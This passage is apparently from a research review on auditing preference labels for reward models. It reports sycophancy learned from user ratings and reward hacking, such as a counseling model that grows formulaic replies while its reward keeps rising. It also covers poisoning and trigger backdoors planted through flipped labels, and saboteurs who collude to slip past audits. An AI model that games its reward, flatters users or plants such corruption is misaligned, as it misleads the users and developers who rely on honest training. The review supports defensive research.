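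As with the labels in Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, the person who wrote the prompt also judged the response, although these ratings were not pairwise comparisons. Most of the ratings may have been honest and useful, since a thumbs-down, as the company says, usually means that something went wrong. But a slight bias toward agreement across many ratings would be enough to cause trouble under strong optimization, even if hardly any single rating looked like an error.

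The checks before release missed the problem for a related reason. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and its automatic evaluations generally looked good. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences. If users' approval had helped cause the problem, measuring their approval again was unlikely to reveal it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

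### What this means for finding bad labels

Many detectors look for labels that strongly contradict the reward model, so they may work worst on the errors most likely to cause reward hacking. This is an inference from separate experiments, since none of the studies in this section measured both how detectable an error was and how much harm it did after optimization.

In the example at the beginning, one-sided errors reverse 15 of the 100 labels comparing an agreeing response with a correcting one, leaving 55 that favor agreement and 45 that favor correction. A reward model trained on these labels gives the agreeing response a margin of +0.2. A detector that flags labels that contradict the model's preference will flag the 45 that favor correction, all of which are right, and miss the 15 wrong ones. RE-PO, assuming a reliability of 0.9, would give each wrong label a 92 percent chance of being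 correct and each of the 45 right ones an 88 percent chance.

By contrast, suppose an annotator clicks the wrong button on a comparison with a margin of 4. RE-PO gives that label only a 14 percent chance of being correct, so the error is easy to find. But almost all other annotators would choose the better response in similar comparisons, so removing the error changes the reward model little. Auditors could find hundreds of these errors and report a high success rate without addressing the cause of reward hacking.

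The evidence of danger is stronger for shared biases, which push errors in a common direction, than for close calls in general. Both the arithmetic and the formatting experiment support the claim about shared biases. The claim that any error on a close call is dangerous rests mainly on Wu's reversal of low-margin labels, a result that is hard to explain and conflicts with others. Close calls matter mainly because a mild bias is most likely to decide them, and because detectors have little evidence of the error when it does.

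Influence functions are a partial exception if the validation set opposes the bias. An auditor can also test whether the errors lean in one direction without searching for individual errors. The auditor would collect comparisons in which exactly one response has a suspected feature, such as agreement, length or lists, and ask experts to relabel them. In the example with 100 comparisons, random flips at 25 percent would produce 25 differences between the original and expert labels, 15 favoring agreement and 10 favoring correction. The one-sided errors would produce 15 differences, all favoring agreement.

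This test requires the auditor to name the feature in advance, and it wouldn't have found the problem in OLMo's data, where the labels on mixed pairs opposed sycophancy. To catch such cases, the auditor also has to optimize a language model against the reward model, or at least run Best-of-N, and measure whether the feature becomes more common.

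## Can an audit catch deliberate corruption?

Annotators who corrupt labels on purpose can choose which errors to make. Reversing every label is the crudest sabotage and the easiest to detect and repair. An annotator who labels carefully except on one topic can do more damage and still have a better overall record than most honest annotators.

### Liars, guessers and part-time saboteurs

Suppose two honest annotators have reliabilities of 0.8, and a third reverses so many labels that their reliability is 0.1. The honest two agree on 68 percent of comparisons, but each agrees with the liar on only 26 percent. A guesser would agree with them half the time, so a rate this far below half is evidence that the liar usually knows the right answer. A latent-class model therefore gives the liar a negative voting weight. Once inverted, the liar's labels are as informative as those of an honest annotator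 with a reliability of 0.9. (An annotator who misread which end of the scale meant A would look the same, and the same inversion would fix it.)

Inverting a guesser's labels recovers nothing, but the model can simply ignore them.

Suppose an annotator gives the wrong answer on every comparison about one topic, which makes up 1 percent of the comparisons, and labels the rest honestly with a reliability of 0.9. Their overall reliability is 0.891. Even with a perfect answer key, an auditor would need about 12,500 of this person's labels to tell 0.891 from 0.9 with a 5 percent risk of error in each direction, and honest annotators differ from each other by much more than that. As with an annotator who is ignorant about one topic, the wrong labels get nearly full weight because the annotator's overall record is good.

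Honest annotators who label the same comparisons can outvote one saboteur who corrupts only selected comparisons, but they may lose to two who collude. Suppose three honest annotators with estimated reliabilities of 0.8 choose the right response, and two colluders with estimated reliabilities of 0.95 choose the wrong one. A majority vote would pick the right response, but the latent-class model gives odds of 19²/4³, or about 5.6 to 1, in favor of the wrong one. This happens because the colluders earned their high reliability estimates by labeling other comparisons honestly.

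An auditor who suspects a particular topic can check it directly. On 20 comparisons about that topic, an honest annotator with a reliability of 0.9 would make about 2 errors, and the saboteur would make 20. But if the auditor picks 20 of the saboteur's labels at random, there is an 82 percent chance that none of them concerns the topic.

### When colluders are the majority

Suppose two annotators are honest and three reverse their answers, and each departs from their usual behavior 10 percent of the time. Annotators in the same group agree 82 percent of the time, and annotators in different groups agree 18 percent of the time. An auditor can use these rates to separate the two groups, but not to tell which one is honest. A Dawid-Skene model that starts from the majority vote treats the larger group as accurate, estimates the honest annotators' reliability at 0.1, and inverts their labels.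 The same sign problem arises when most annotators are wrong by accident.

When most raters are dishonest, no algorithm can identify the honest ones from the ratings alone. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, point out that a dishonest majority could behave exactly like honest raters, except with the items shuffled, so some trusted ratings are needed to tell them apart. They prove that a manager can provide enough by personally rating a small random sample of items, even if the dishonest raters collude. If a share α of raters is reliable, at most 1/α separate groups can be that large, so the manager can check each large group against the sample. The number of ratings the manager needs does not grow with the number of raters or items.

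Their guarantee is that the average quality of the items the manager selects falls short of that of the best possible selection by at most ε. With ε at 0.1, a saboteur can corrupt 1 percent of items without violating the guarantee. Tightening ε to 0.01 requires roughly 100 times as many ratings from the manager and, under their bound, 10,000 times as many from each rater. The proof also assumes that reliable raters err independently.

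Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, simulated 60 annotators who chose among three labels. The colluders all gave the same wrong answer on half the items and the right answer on the rest. As the share of colluders grew, Dawid-Skene's accuracy fell quickly to 50 percent, the same as always accepting the colluders' answer. Majority voting declined more slowly. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review, also warns that collusion is especially damaging to methods that assume independent annotators.

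Traganitis and Giannakis sort annotators into two groups by their patterns of agreement. To tell which group is honest, they must assume that most annotators are honest or know one they can trust. Their method stayed accurate with many colluders, but it missed colluders who corrupted only a few items and otherwise made the same kinds of errors as honest annotators. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) similarly found that malicious workers can blend in with normal ones while increasing the errors on items they choose.

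### What attribution needs to know

Gradient-based attribution doesn't depend on an annotator's record, so a good reputation doesn't protect a saboteur. But it works only if the validation set contains the behavior the saboteur is corrupting, and the defender may not know what that behavior is.

The saboteur from the first section prefers harmful responses only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Representing this preference adds a third feature to the earlier two-feature reward model, which equals 1 only when the response is harmful and the prompt contains the phrase. If no validation comparison contains the phrase, the third entry of the validation gradient is zero. Attribution could still flag the label because the chosen response is worse in quality, but this signal weakens as the reward model learns the trigger and the label's gradient shrinks.

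The auditor's job is much easier once someone has observed a bad output. The auditor can pair that output with a good response to the same prompt, label the good response as preferred, and use several such comparisons as the validation set. Goodfire's search for the cause of OLMo's harmful compliance also started from observed outputs, although it used activations rather than gradients.

Working backward like this requires the training data, the trained model, and a bad output that can be reproduced. The auditor should first check whether the reward model scores the bad response above the good one. If it doesn't, the cause may be elsewhere, such as in the language model's earlier training. The search works best when few comparisons caused the behavior, which is likely if a small group planted it. If several of the top-ranked labels come from one annotator, the auditor can reread everything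 that person labeled on the topic.

### How few labels are enough?

In 2023, Casper and colleagues were unsure whether an attacker could plant a trigger through human feedback. Experiments have since shown that small amounts of corrupted preference data can change a model, with or without a trigger. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons that favored responses praising or criticizing a chosen company or group. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) reversed existing labels to make a model write longer responses, then looked for ways to get a similar effect with fewer reversals. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) planted false statements, and *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) planted a negative attitude toward AI.

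| Study | Corrupted share | Model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 1% or 4.6%, added | FLAN-T5 XL reward model | Preferred the planted responses to the originally chosen ones 80–95% of the time |
| Kusaka and colleagues | 5%, reversed | Phi-3.5-mini and two Llama-2 models, trained with DPO | Responses 25–163% longer |
| Kusaka and colleagues, fewer reversals | 3.5–4.6%, reversed | Same models | Responses 27–127% longer |
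| Hillel and colleagues | 10% of 2,000 examples | Zephyr-7B | Chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice trials |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | 10% of comparisons | Two language models, trained with DPO | Expressed the planted attitude more often |

*SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which even smaller shares were enough to plant a trigger through DPO (0.5 percent of the data poisoned) and to manipulate a model (0.3 percent of labels reversed).

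Ordinary tests showed little or no sign of the poisoning. The poisoned reward models in *Best-of-Venom* were about 72 percent accurate on normal comparisons, the same as the clean ones. Zephyr's score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 63.2 to 62.9, and the models with the planted attitude still improved on their HH benchmark. In most of Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments, one round of best-of-N, which means training on the top-scoring responses, doubled how often the language model produced the planted content.

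Most of these tests gave the attacker more power than a dishonest annotator has. Baumgärtner and colleagues wrote new responses as well as labels. Hillel and colleagues' 97 percent is an upper bound because they put the examples directly into the training data. They also report, however, that an ordinary user's votes can plant false claims. An annotator can usually change only labels, as in Kusaka and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments targeted length, which a reward model learns easily and an auditor can easily measure.

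Researchers disagree about whether an attack's success depends on the number of corrupted examples or their share of the dataset. Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the number matters, so a bigger dataset gives no extra protection. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite a theoretical result that an attacker must add comparisons in proportion to the dataset's size. Both could be right. Collecting more honest labels makes a behavior harder to corrupt if those labels cover it, but may not help if the behavior depends on a phrase that never occurs in honest data.

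Yang and colleagues' own result fits this explanation. They studied models that score responses by a weighted sum of fixed features, where reversing one label changes the gradient by a limited amount. They prove that the number of reversals an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to how strongly the clean labels pull the model away from the attacker's goal. Where that pull is weak, a few reversals may be enough. Suppose 160 of 160,000 comparisons concern one topic, and annotators label 144 of them correctly. Reversing 65 of those correct labels would make most labels on the topic wrong but change only 0.04 percent of the dataset. An auditor therefore can't assume that a low overall rate of corruption is harmless.

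Kusaka and colleagues prove that the minimum number of reversals also rises with richer features, provided the features are fixed. On a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, which was small relative to the number of features in their models, they found no way to reduce the number of reversals.

### Can harm spread from one topic to others?

Corrupting the labels on one topic may also affect a reward model's judgments on other topics. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, studied this effect, called emergent misalignment, in reward models. They fine-tuned two public models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 comparisons about either medicine or finance in which the response labeled as better gave plausible but harmful advice. In one comparison, a two-year-old had just had a first seizure with a fever. The chosen response said there was usually no need to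 rush to the emergency department, and the rejected one said she had to see a medical professional that day.

Before this training, the Llama-based model never preferred the harmful response in the test comparisons. After the medical training, it did so in 86.0 percent of comparisons across the seven other domains, which included law, sports and computer security, and after the financial training, in 97.3 percent. A control model, trained to prefer the more polite of two sound medical answers, preferred the harmful response in 9.5 percent of all test comparisons. On open-ended questions unrelated to advice in these domains, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful response less often, 17 percent of the time after medical training and 37 percent after financial training.

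A standard benchmark would hardly have revealed the change. The model's overall score on RewardBench 2 fell from 83.8 to 78.5 after medical training and to 79.0 after financial training, still above the unmodified Qwen-based model's 77.9. The margin between sound and harmful advice changed much more. At first, the Llama-based model scored sound advice about 37 points higher on average. Politeness training alone cut this lead to 3 points, and the harmful training turned it into a deficit of about the same size. A collapse in margins could prompt an auditor to look closer, but harmless narrow training also causes it.

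The result doesn't show that a few bad labels in a large dataset would have this effect. The reward models had already been trained on 26 million comparisons and were then trained further on only the 1,000 harmful ones. Puri and Prakash tested essentially one amount of data and did not train a language model against the altered reward models. The closest real threat is that someone alters a public reward model before a developer downloads it. Auditing the developer's own labels would not detect the change.

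If the effects of smaller amounts of corruption also spread across topics, the corruption could be easier to detect, because a validation set about law might expose harmful labels about medicine. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Defenses that researchers have tested

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a method that limits the damage from corrupted labels without trying to identify them, and it needs no trusted labels. The effect of a reversed label on the gradient depends on how much the features of the two responses differ, which the defender can calculate without knowing whether the label is correct. If the defender expects at most K reversals, the method removes the K comparisons with the largest differences or gives them less weight.

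They tested the defense on 160,000 comparisons with 30 percent of the labels reversed, using a small model built on fixed text features. When the attack targeted the comparisons with the largest differences, removing suspect comparisons reduced the trained model's divergence from a clean one from 0.155 to 0.018. This was the most favorable test, because the defense removes the same kind of comparison that the attack corrupts. When the attack steered the model toward a chosen goal, removing comparisons reduced the divergence by 9 percent and lowering their weights reduced it by 5 percent, compared with a penalty that only kept the model near its starting point. With fewer reversals, the defense could do more harm than the attack, because it also discards good data. The 30 percent rate is a stress test, and most of the poisoning studies above corrupted a much smaller share of the data.

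*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines the trained reward model instead. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features activate unusually strongly when a trigger reverses the model's preference, and suppressing them substantially reduced wrong preferences without retraining. But the researchers found those features by comparing normal inputs with altered ones, so a defender would need examples of the trigger or of something that affects the model similarly.

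Baumgärtner and colleagues found that detection was ineffective against their poisoned comparisons because the planted responses closely resembled the originals. Using separate data for the reward model and for the language model's initial training weakened the attack, and developers can do this without knowing what an attacker wants.

### Making sabotage harder before labeling starts

If annotators can choose their tasks, a small group can take most of the comparisons on one topic. Random assignment prevents this. If 10 percent of annotators collude, they will label only about 10 percent of the comparisons on any topic, on average.

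Assigning several annotators to each comparison further reduces colluders' influence. If colluders control 10 percent of accounts and annotators are assigned at random, they form a majority on 2.8 percent of comparisons with three annotators each, and on 0.9 percent with five. When they are outnumbered, their corrupt labels conflict with honest ones, which gives the auditor evidence about who is corrupting which topic. To save money, a company could collect the extra labels only on sensitive topics, without telling annotators which ones. It also has to stop one person from opening many accounts, since that would increase the colluders' share.

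Keeping annotator identities with the labels allows a company that finds one corrupted label to recheck the same person's other work.

Users give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to responses to their own prompts, so a company can't assign raters at random. It could instead have paid annotators judge a random sample of the rated conversations, plus those on any topic where a few accounts supply most of the ratings. It could then compare the annotators' judgments with the users' before training.

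## Does cleaning the labels give a better reward model?

An auditor who has flagged a comparison can delete it, flip its label, give it less weight, pay for a new label, or train on the full spread of annotators' answers. The best choice depends on what went wrong.

| Fault | Suitable treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slip on a clear case | Flip | The opposite label is almost certainly right |
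| Two bad responses, or no real preference | Delete | Neither label says much about quality |
| Careless annotator | Less weight | Some of the labels are still right |
| Lack of knowledge | Relabel, using experts or search tools | Another uninformed annotator would probably make the same mistake |
| Shared bias | Relabel, using people without the bias | More ordinary annotators would repeat it |
| Different values | Keep the spread | Neither answer is wrong |

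In practice, the auditor usually has a list of suspicious labels and doesn't know the fault behind each one.

### What deletion costs

Of the 100 comparisons that Min and colleagues' influence scores ranked as most harmful, 47 had wrong labels and 38 had correct ones. Deleting every comparison on such a list would therefore remove almost as many correct labels as wrong ones.

Whether cleaning the labels is worthwhile depends on how much damage a wrong label does. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that if labels flip at random at rate ε, its training method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as it would with clean labels. So n noisy comparisons are worth about n(1 − 2ε)² clean ones. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, 1,500 of them with wrong labels, and an auditor flags 1,000 comparisons, 500 of which have wrong labels.

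| Treatment of the flagged comparisons | Comparisons left | Wrong labels | Worth in clean comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 10,000 | 1,500 | 4,900 |
| Flip | 10,000 | 1,500 | 4,900 |
| Delete | 9,000 | 1,000 | 5,440 |
| Relabel, 75% accuracy | 10,000 | 1,250 | 5,630 |
| Relabel, 95% accuracy | 10,000 | 1,050 | 6,240 |

Deleting the flagged labels helps about as much as collecting 11 percent more data, even though it discards 500 correct labels. Flipping them doesn't help, because it corrects 500 labels and makes 500 others wrong. With these numbers, flipping beats deletion only if more than about 69 percent of the flagged labels are wrong, and leaving them alone beats deletion if fewer than 31 percent are wrong. Paying annotators who are right 75 percent of the time to relabel them is only slightly better than deleting them.

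The formula assumes random errors. If the errors favor one kind of response, flipping can overcorrect. Suppose the longer response is better in 500 of 1,000 comparisons, but annotators chose it in 600. The auditor flags 200 of those 600 choices, including all 100 wrong ones. Deleting them leaves 400 choices of the longer response and 400 of the shorter, which removes the bias. Flipping them leaves 400 and 600, so the reward model would favor short responses as much as it used to favor long ones. Min and colleagues' automatic reversals had a similar effect.

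### Cleaning with a committee of reward models

Studies of label cleaning usually measure a reward model's test accuracy or the win rate of a language model trained on the cleaned data. Few measure resistance to optimization, which is how far a language model can raise its reward before its responses get worse. RE-PO's gains, for instance, were in win rate, and pruning by influence did not significantly improve test accuracy. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators.

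Yeh and colleagues turned their study of HH, in which eight reward models voted on each label, into a cleaning method called Source-Aware Cleaning. It has three rules:

- Flip the label if all eight reward models reject it, since the cause is often a plain mistake.
- Delete a harmlessness comparison if only one to three of the models agree with its label, since both responses are often bad.
- Keep everything else, including comparisons that divide people because of their tastes.

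By the proportions in the paper, these rules flip the labels on about 7 percent of HH and delete about 8 percent of it. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the cleaned data and on the original data, and GPT-4o compared the two models' responses to 100 prompts. The model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77 percent of the time, a higher rate than any of ten other cleaning methods achieved. With three other training algorithms in place of DPO, the rate was between 71 and 73 percent.

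A win-tie rate counts every tie as a success, so two equally good models would both score above 50 percent. With 100 prompts, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, which makes small differences between cleaning methods hard to interpret.

The paper also reports that accuracy rose from 72 to 83 percent, but the researchers tested each model on its own test set. If they cleaned the second test set by the same rules, an unchanged model could show the same gain. Suppose that model ranks responses much as the committee does, so that before cleaning it got all the flipped comparisons and three quarters of the deleted ones wrong. Cleaning only the test set would raise its accuracy from 72 to about 84 percent.

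In a broader test, Yeh and Li applied 13 cleaning methods to four datasets, trained Llama-3-8B on each cleaned dataset, and scored its responses with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning. In 30 of the 52 cases, the average score was lower than with the uncleaned data. Yet the win-tie rate was above 50 percent in 45 of the 52, so the 77 percent for Source-Aware Cleaning may overstate the improvement.

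One method raised the average score on all four datasets. It deletes a comparison if most of a committee of six reward models reject the label.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Delete if most models reject the label | Flip if most models reject the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

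Five of the methods had both a deletion and a flipping version. Deletion scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons between the two versions. Two of the four exceptions involved flipping only labels that the whole committee rejected. This fits the calculation above, because labels rejected unanimously should be more likely to be wrong.

Yeh and Li read 50 of the comparisons that the majority vote flagged in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Flipping the labels can't repair those comparisons, and some of the flagged labels were correct.

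They conclude that removing 20 to 30 percent of the data works best, but the evidence is mixed. On UltraFeedback, one method's average score fell steadily from 3.99 to 3.73 as the share removed rose from 10 to 40 percent, compared with 4.11 for the uncleaned data. The judge and the cleaning committee may also share a bias, such as a preference for length, in which case the judge would score the committee's biased deletions as improvements.

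### Quality and quantity at a larger scale

The largest experiment trained reward models directly. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets and kept 26 million after a process that combined people and language models.

In the first stage, people checked a small set of comparisons under a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual questions and to have a language model run code. Several language models then labeled a larger set, with similar human-checked comparisons in their prompts as examples. The team trained a reward model on the machine labels, tested it on the human-checked comparisons, and looked for new comparisons similar to those it got wrong. After eight rounds, they had about a million comparisons.

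The second stage used no new human labels. If the best reward model so far agreed with a comparison's existing label, the team kept the label. Otherwise, language models judged the comparison again. This saves a lot of work, but a wrong label is not rechecked if it matches the reward model's own bias.

In a test on an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to the small starting set did not improve the reward model, while adding curated comparisons kept improving it. Flipping the labels of comparisons that curation had rejected, then putting them back in the data, helped further. In the final models, this raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Yeh and Li got a different result from flipping, perhaps because better checks here meant that a higher share of the rejected labels were wrong.

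The team also compared ways of checking labels in a single round. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and human curation raised it by 2.3. A separate experiment varied what the human annotators had to work with:

| Human annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
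| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full protocol | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The first gain is too small to mean much, because reward models trained on the three groups' comparisons already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. Asking another person to look at the same screen may therefore achieve very little. The larger gain came when annotators could find out things the original annotators may not have known.

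These are mostly gains in test accuracy, and according to the paper, higher scores on RewardBench don't reliably carry over to other benchmarks. The paper also includes some evidence about optimization. Nearly all the new models kept selecting better responses as N grew in Best-of-N sampling on five tasks with checkable answers. That is encouraging, but reinforcement learning can move a language model much further from its usual responses than Best-of-N does.

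### Finding the feature first

Earlier methods for detecting a shared bias required the auditor to suspect it in advance. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead finds candidate biases from the data. The method converts both responses in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder describes each difference with about four of 32 learned features. A language model names each feature from examples, and a regression estimates how much the feature affects people's choices after controlling for response length.

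In Arena, the strongest preference was against refusals, which lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The researchers read comparisons with high values of this feature. In these, one response had usually refused a toxic request correctly, while the other often provided unsafe content. Annotators overwhelmingly chose the second.

A 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on the original labels chose the safe response only 8.9 percent of the time on RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25 percent. With the 1,000 labels that had the highest values of the feature flipped, this rose to 46.2 percent. Scores for mathematics, following instructions and other abilities did not change significantly.

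This is the clearest case for flipping, because the labels all leaned the same way and the auditor had a reason to reject that direction. A reliability model would probably have rated these annotators highly, since they agreed with each other. However, they may not have made mistakes, because some Arena visitors presumably wanted the unsafe content. Flipping their labels replaces their preference with the developer's policy, which is a correction under Coyne's extension model but falsifies the data under the evidence model.

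Developers can also use the same method to find where a model should keep a range of answers. In Community Alignment, most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18 percent preferred paragraphs. Learning each annotator's preference on this feature from up to 16 of their conversations slightly improved predictions of their other choices. A developer could personalize formatting this way without personalizing politics or safety.

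The method is poorly suited to factual errors. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers from the data, partly because the numerical representations are unlikely to capture whether an answer is true. They measured the corrected reward model's accuracy on benchmarks but did not optimize a language model against it.

### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

A developer could skip the audit and use a training loss that tolerates noise. Chowdhury and colleagues' version, rDPO, assumes that every label flips with the same known probability ε. It combines the loss for the recorded label, L, with the loss for the opposite label, L′:

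rDPO loss = [(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. The correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the magnitude of every label's gradient with respect to the margin. At ε = 0.1 this adds 0.125, so the gradient for a label with a margin of −4 has magnitude 1.11 instead of 0.98. The correction also increases the gradients of wrong labels, so it depends on correct labels outnumbering them.

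The correction works well when its assumption holds. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews after randomly flipping 40 percent of the labels. The average reward, measured by a separate sentiment model, was 0.99 with rDPO and 0.88 with DPO. DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. Using the same correction to train a reward model raised the result of reinforcement learning from 0.78 to 0.94. On HH with its original labels, rDPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51 percent and DPO improved it by 46 percent.

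Other losses make different assumptions. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) alternates between training with a loss that reduces the influence of labels that contradict the model and dropping the comparisons with the highest loss. The paper reports that randomly flipping 40 percent of the labels reduced the win rate by at most 4 percent. Hölder-DPO, described earlier, almost ignores labels that contradict the model in the extreme, and it can also estimate the share of wrong labels without trusted data.

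| Method | What it assumes about the errors |
|---|---|
| rDPO | Random flips at one known rate below half |
| ROPO | Random flips, and a share to discard that the developer sets in advance |
| Hölder-DPO | Fewer than half the labels flipped, and flipped labels that look very unlikely to a model of the clean data |
| FA-DPO | A flip probability that depends on features the developer has listed |
| Trimmed DPO | A limited number of flips, with guarantees only for models built on fixed features |

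Xu and colleagues' FA-DPO in effect deletes a comparison if its estimated flip probability is 0.5 and flips the label if the probability is higher. The last row shows the defense Yang and colleagues designed against deliberate flips.

For Hölder-DPO, Fujisawa and colleagues assume that flipped labels have a probability near zero under the clean model. This assumption fails when the two responses are close in quality.

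When labels share a bias, such a correction can increase the error. In the earlier example of one-sided errors, reversing 15 percent of the labels raised the agreeing response's win rate from 40 to 55 percent. If a developer knew that exact error rate and gave it to rDPO, the loss would correct for random errors and estimate a clean preference of (0.55 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.30), or 57 percent. The margin in favor of agreement, in log-odds, would grow from 0.20 to 0.29.

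These losses also don't replace cleaning on real data. When Yeh and Li trained on uncleaned data, rDPO had lower average scores than ordinary DPO on all four datasets, perhaps because of the settings they used. Deleting the labels that most of the committee rejected raised rDPO's score on all four, for example from 4.24 to 5.39 on HH.

### A corrected reward model that still failed

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that better data may not be enough. In it, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a language model to act as a counselor, using a reward model built from clinical psychologists' preferences. They measured quality separately with MindEval, in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6.

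The reward rose throughout training, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to an average of 3.39 in the last quarter. Replies had become longer and more formulaic, and the share beginning with "Okay" had grown from almost none to about 60 percent.

In a separate training run, another language model read samples of the replies every few steps and looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favor. It found 20, including asking several questions in one reply and giving unrequested lectures on psychology. The researchers then built about 15,000 new comparisons, each pairing a chosen response that had none of these habits with a rejected response to the same prompt that had at least one. They added the new comparisons to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model.

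The new reward model's test accuracy was 78.61 percent, against 78.48 percent for the old one. When the researchers optimized a fresh language model against the new one, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The language model developed mostly different habits this time.

Adding comparisons differs from correcting wrong labels, but it targets reward hacking more directly than most audits could, because the researchers already knew which habits the reward model had encouraged. The change in exploits suggests that the reward model learned something from the new data, but test accuracy barely reflected this and did not predict the next failure.

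### A limit of data correction, or of that dataset?

The way the researchers built the new comparisons may be partly to blame. They required each chosen response to score in the top quarter under the old reward model. If that model had other, unnoticed biases, the chosen responses would tend to reflect them, and the new data could have reinforced them. A language model decided which responses had bad habits, and clinicians might have judged differently. The experiment covered only one task, one private dataset and one round of correction, and the researchers did not compare the result with that of adding 15,000 ordinary comparisons.

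The problem probably occurs elsewhere too, because the new comparisons came from responses that the first language model wrote, and optimization against the new reward model leads to different responses. A finite dataset can't cover every kind of response that a language model might eventually produce.

Some of the exploits don't correspond to a wrong label. Beginning one reply with "Okay" is harmless, and a psychologist who prefers that reply may be right, but it becomes a fault when most replies begin that way. A reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect this, however accurate its labels are. Baldo and colleagues also used the original reward model to score several turns of a conversation together, which could have helped with repetition, but the MindEval score still rose and then fell.

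Repeating the correction several times would help separate the two explanations. If the language model could train for longer and reach a higher peak quality after each round, the first dataset was probably just incomplete. If new exploits kept appearing at the same point in training, it would seem that correcting the data would never put an end to them.

Dynalize, the researchers' own method, adds penalties during training instead. Each time the second language model finds a new habit, a judge starts subtracting points from replies that show it. With the original reward model, this kept the average MindEval score at 3.84 late in training, compared with 3.39 without penalties. Dynalize also did better than training on the reward alone with the corrected reward model. GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and scored MindEval, which could have favored Dynalize, but two other judges found similar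 gains. Dynalize can only penalize habits that have already appeared, and the judge has to check every reply.
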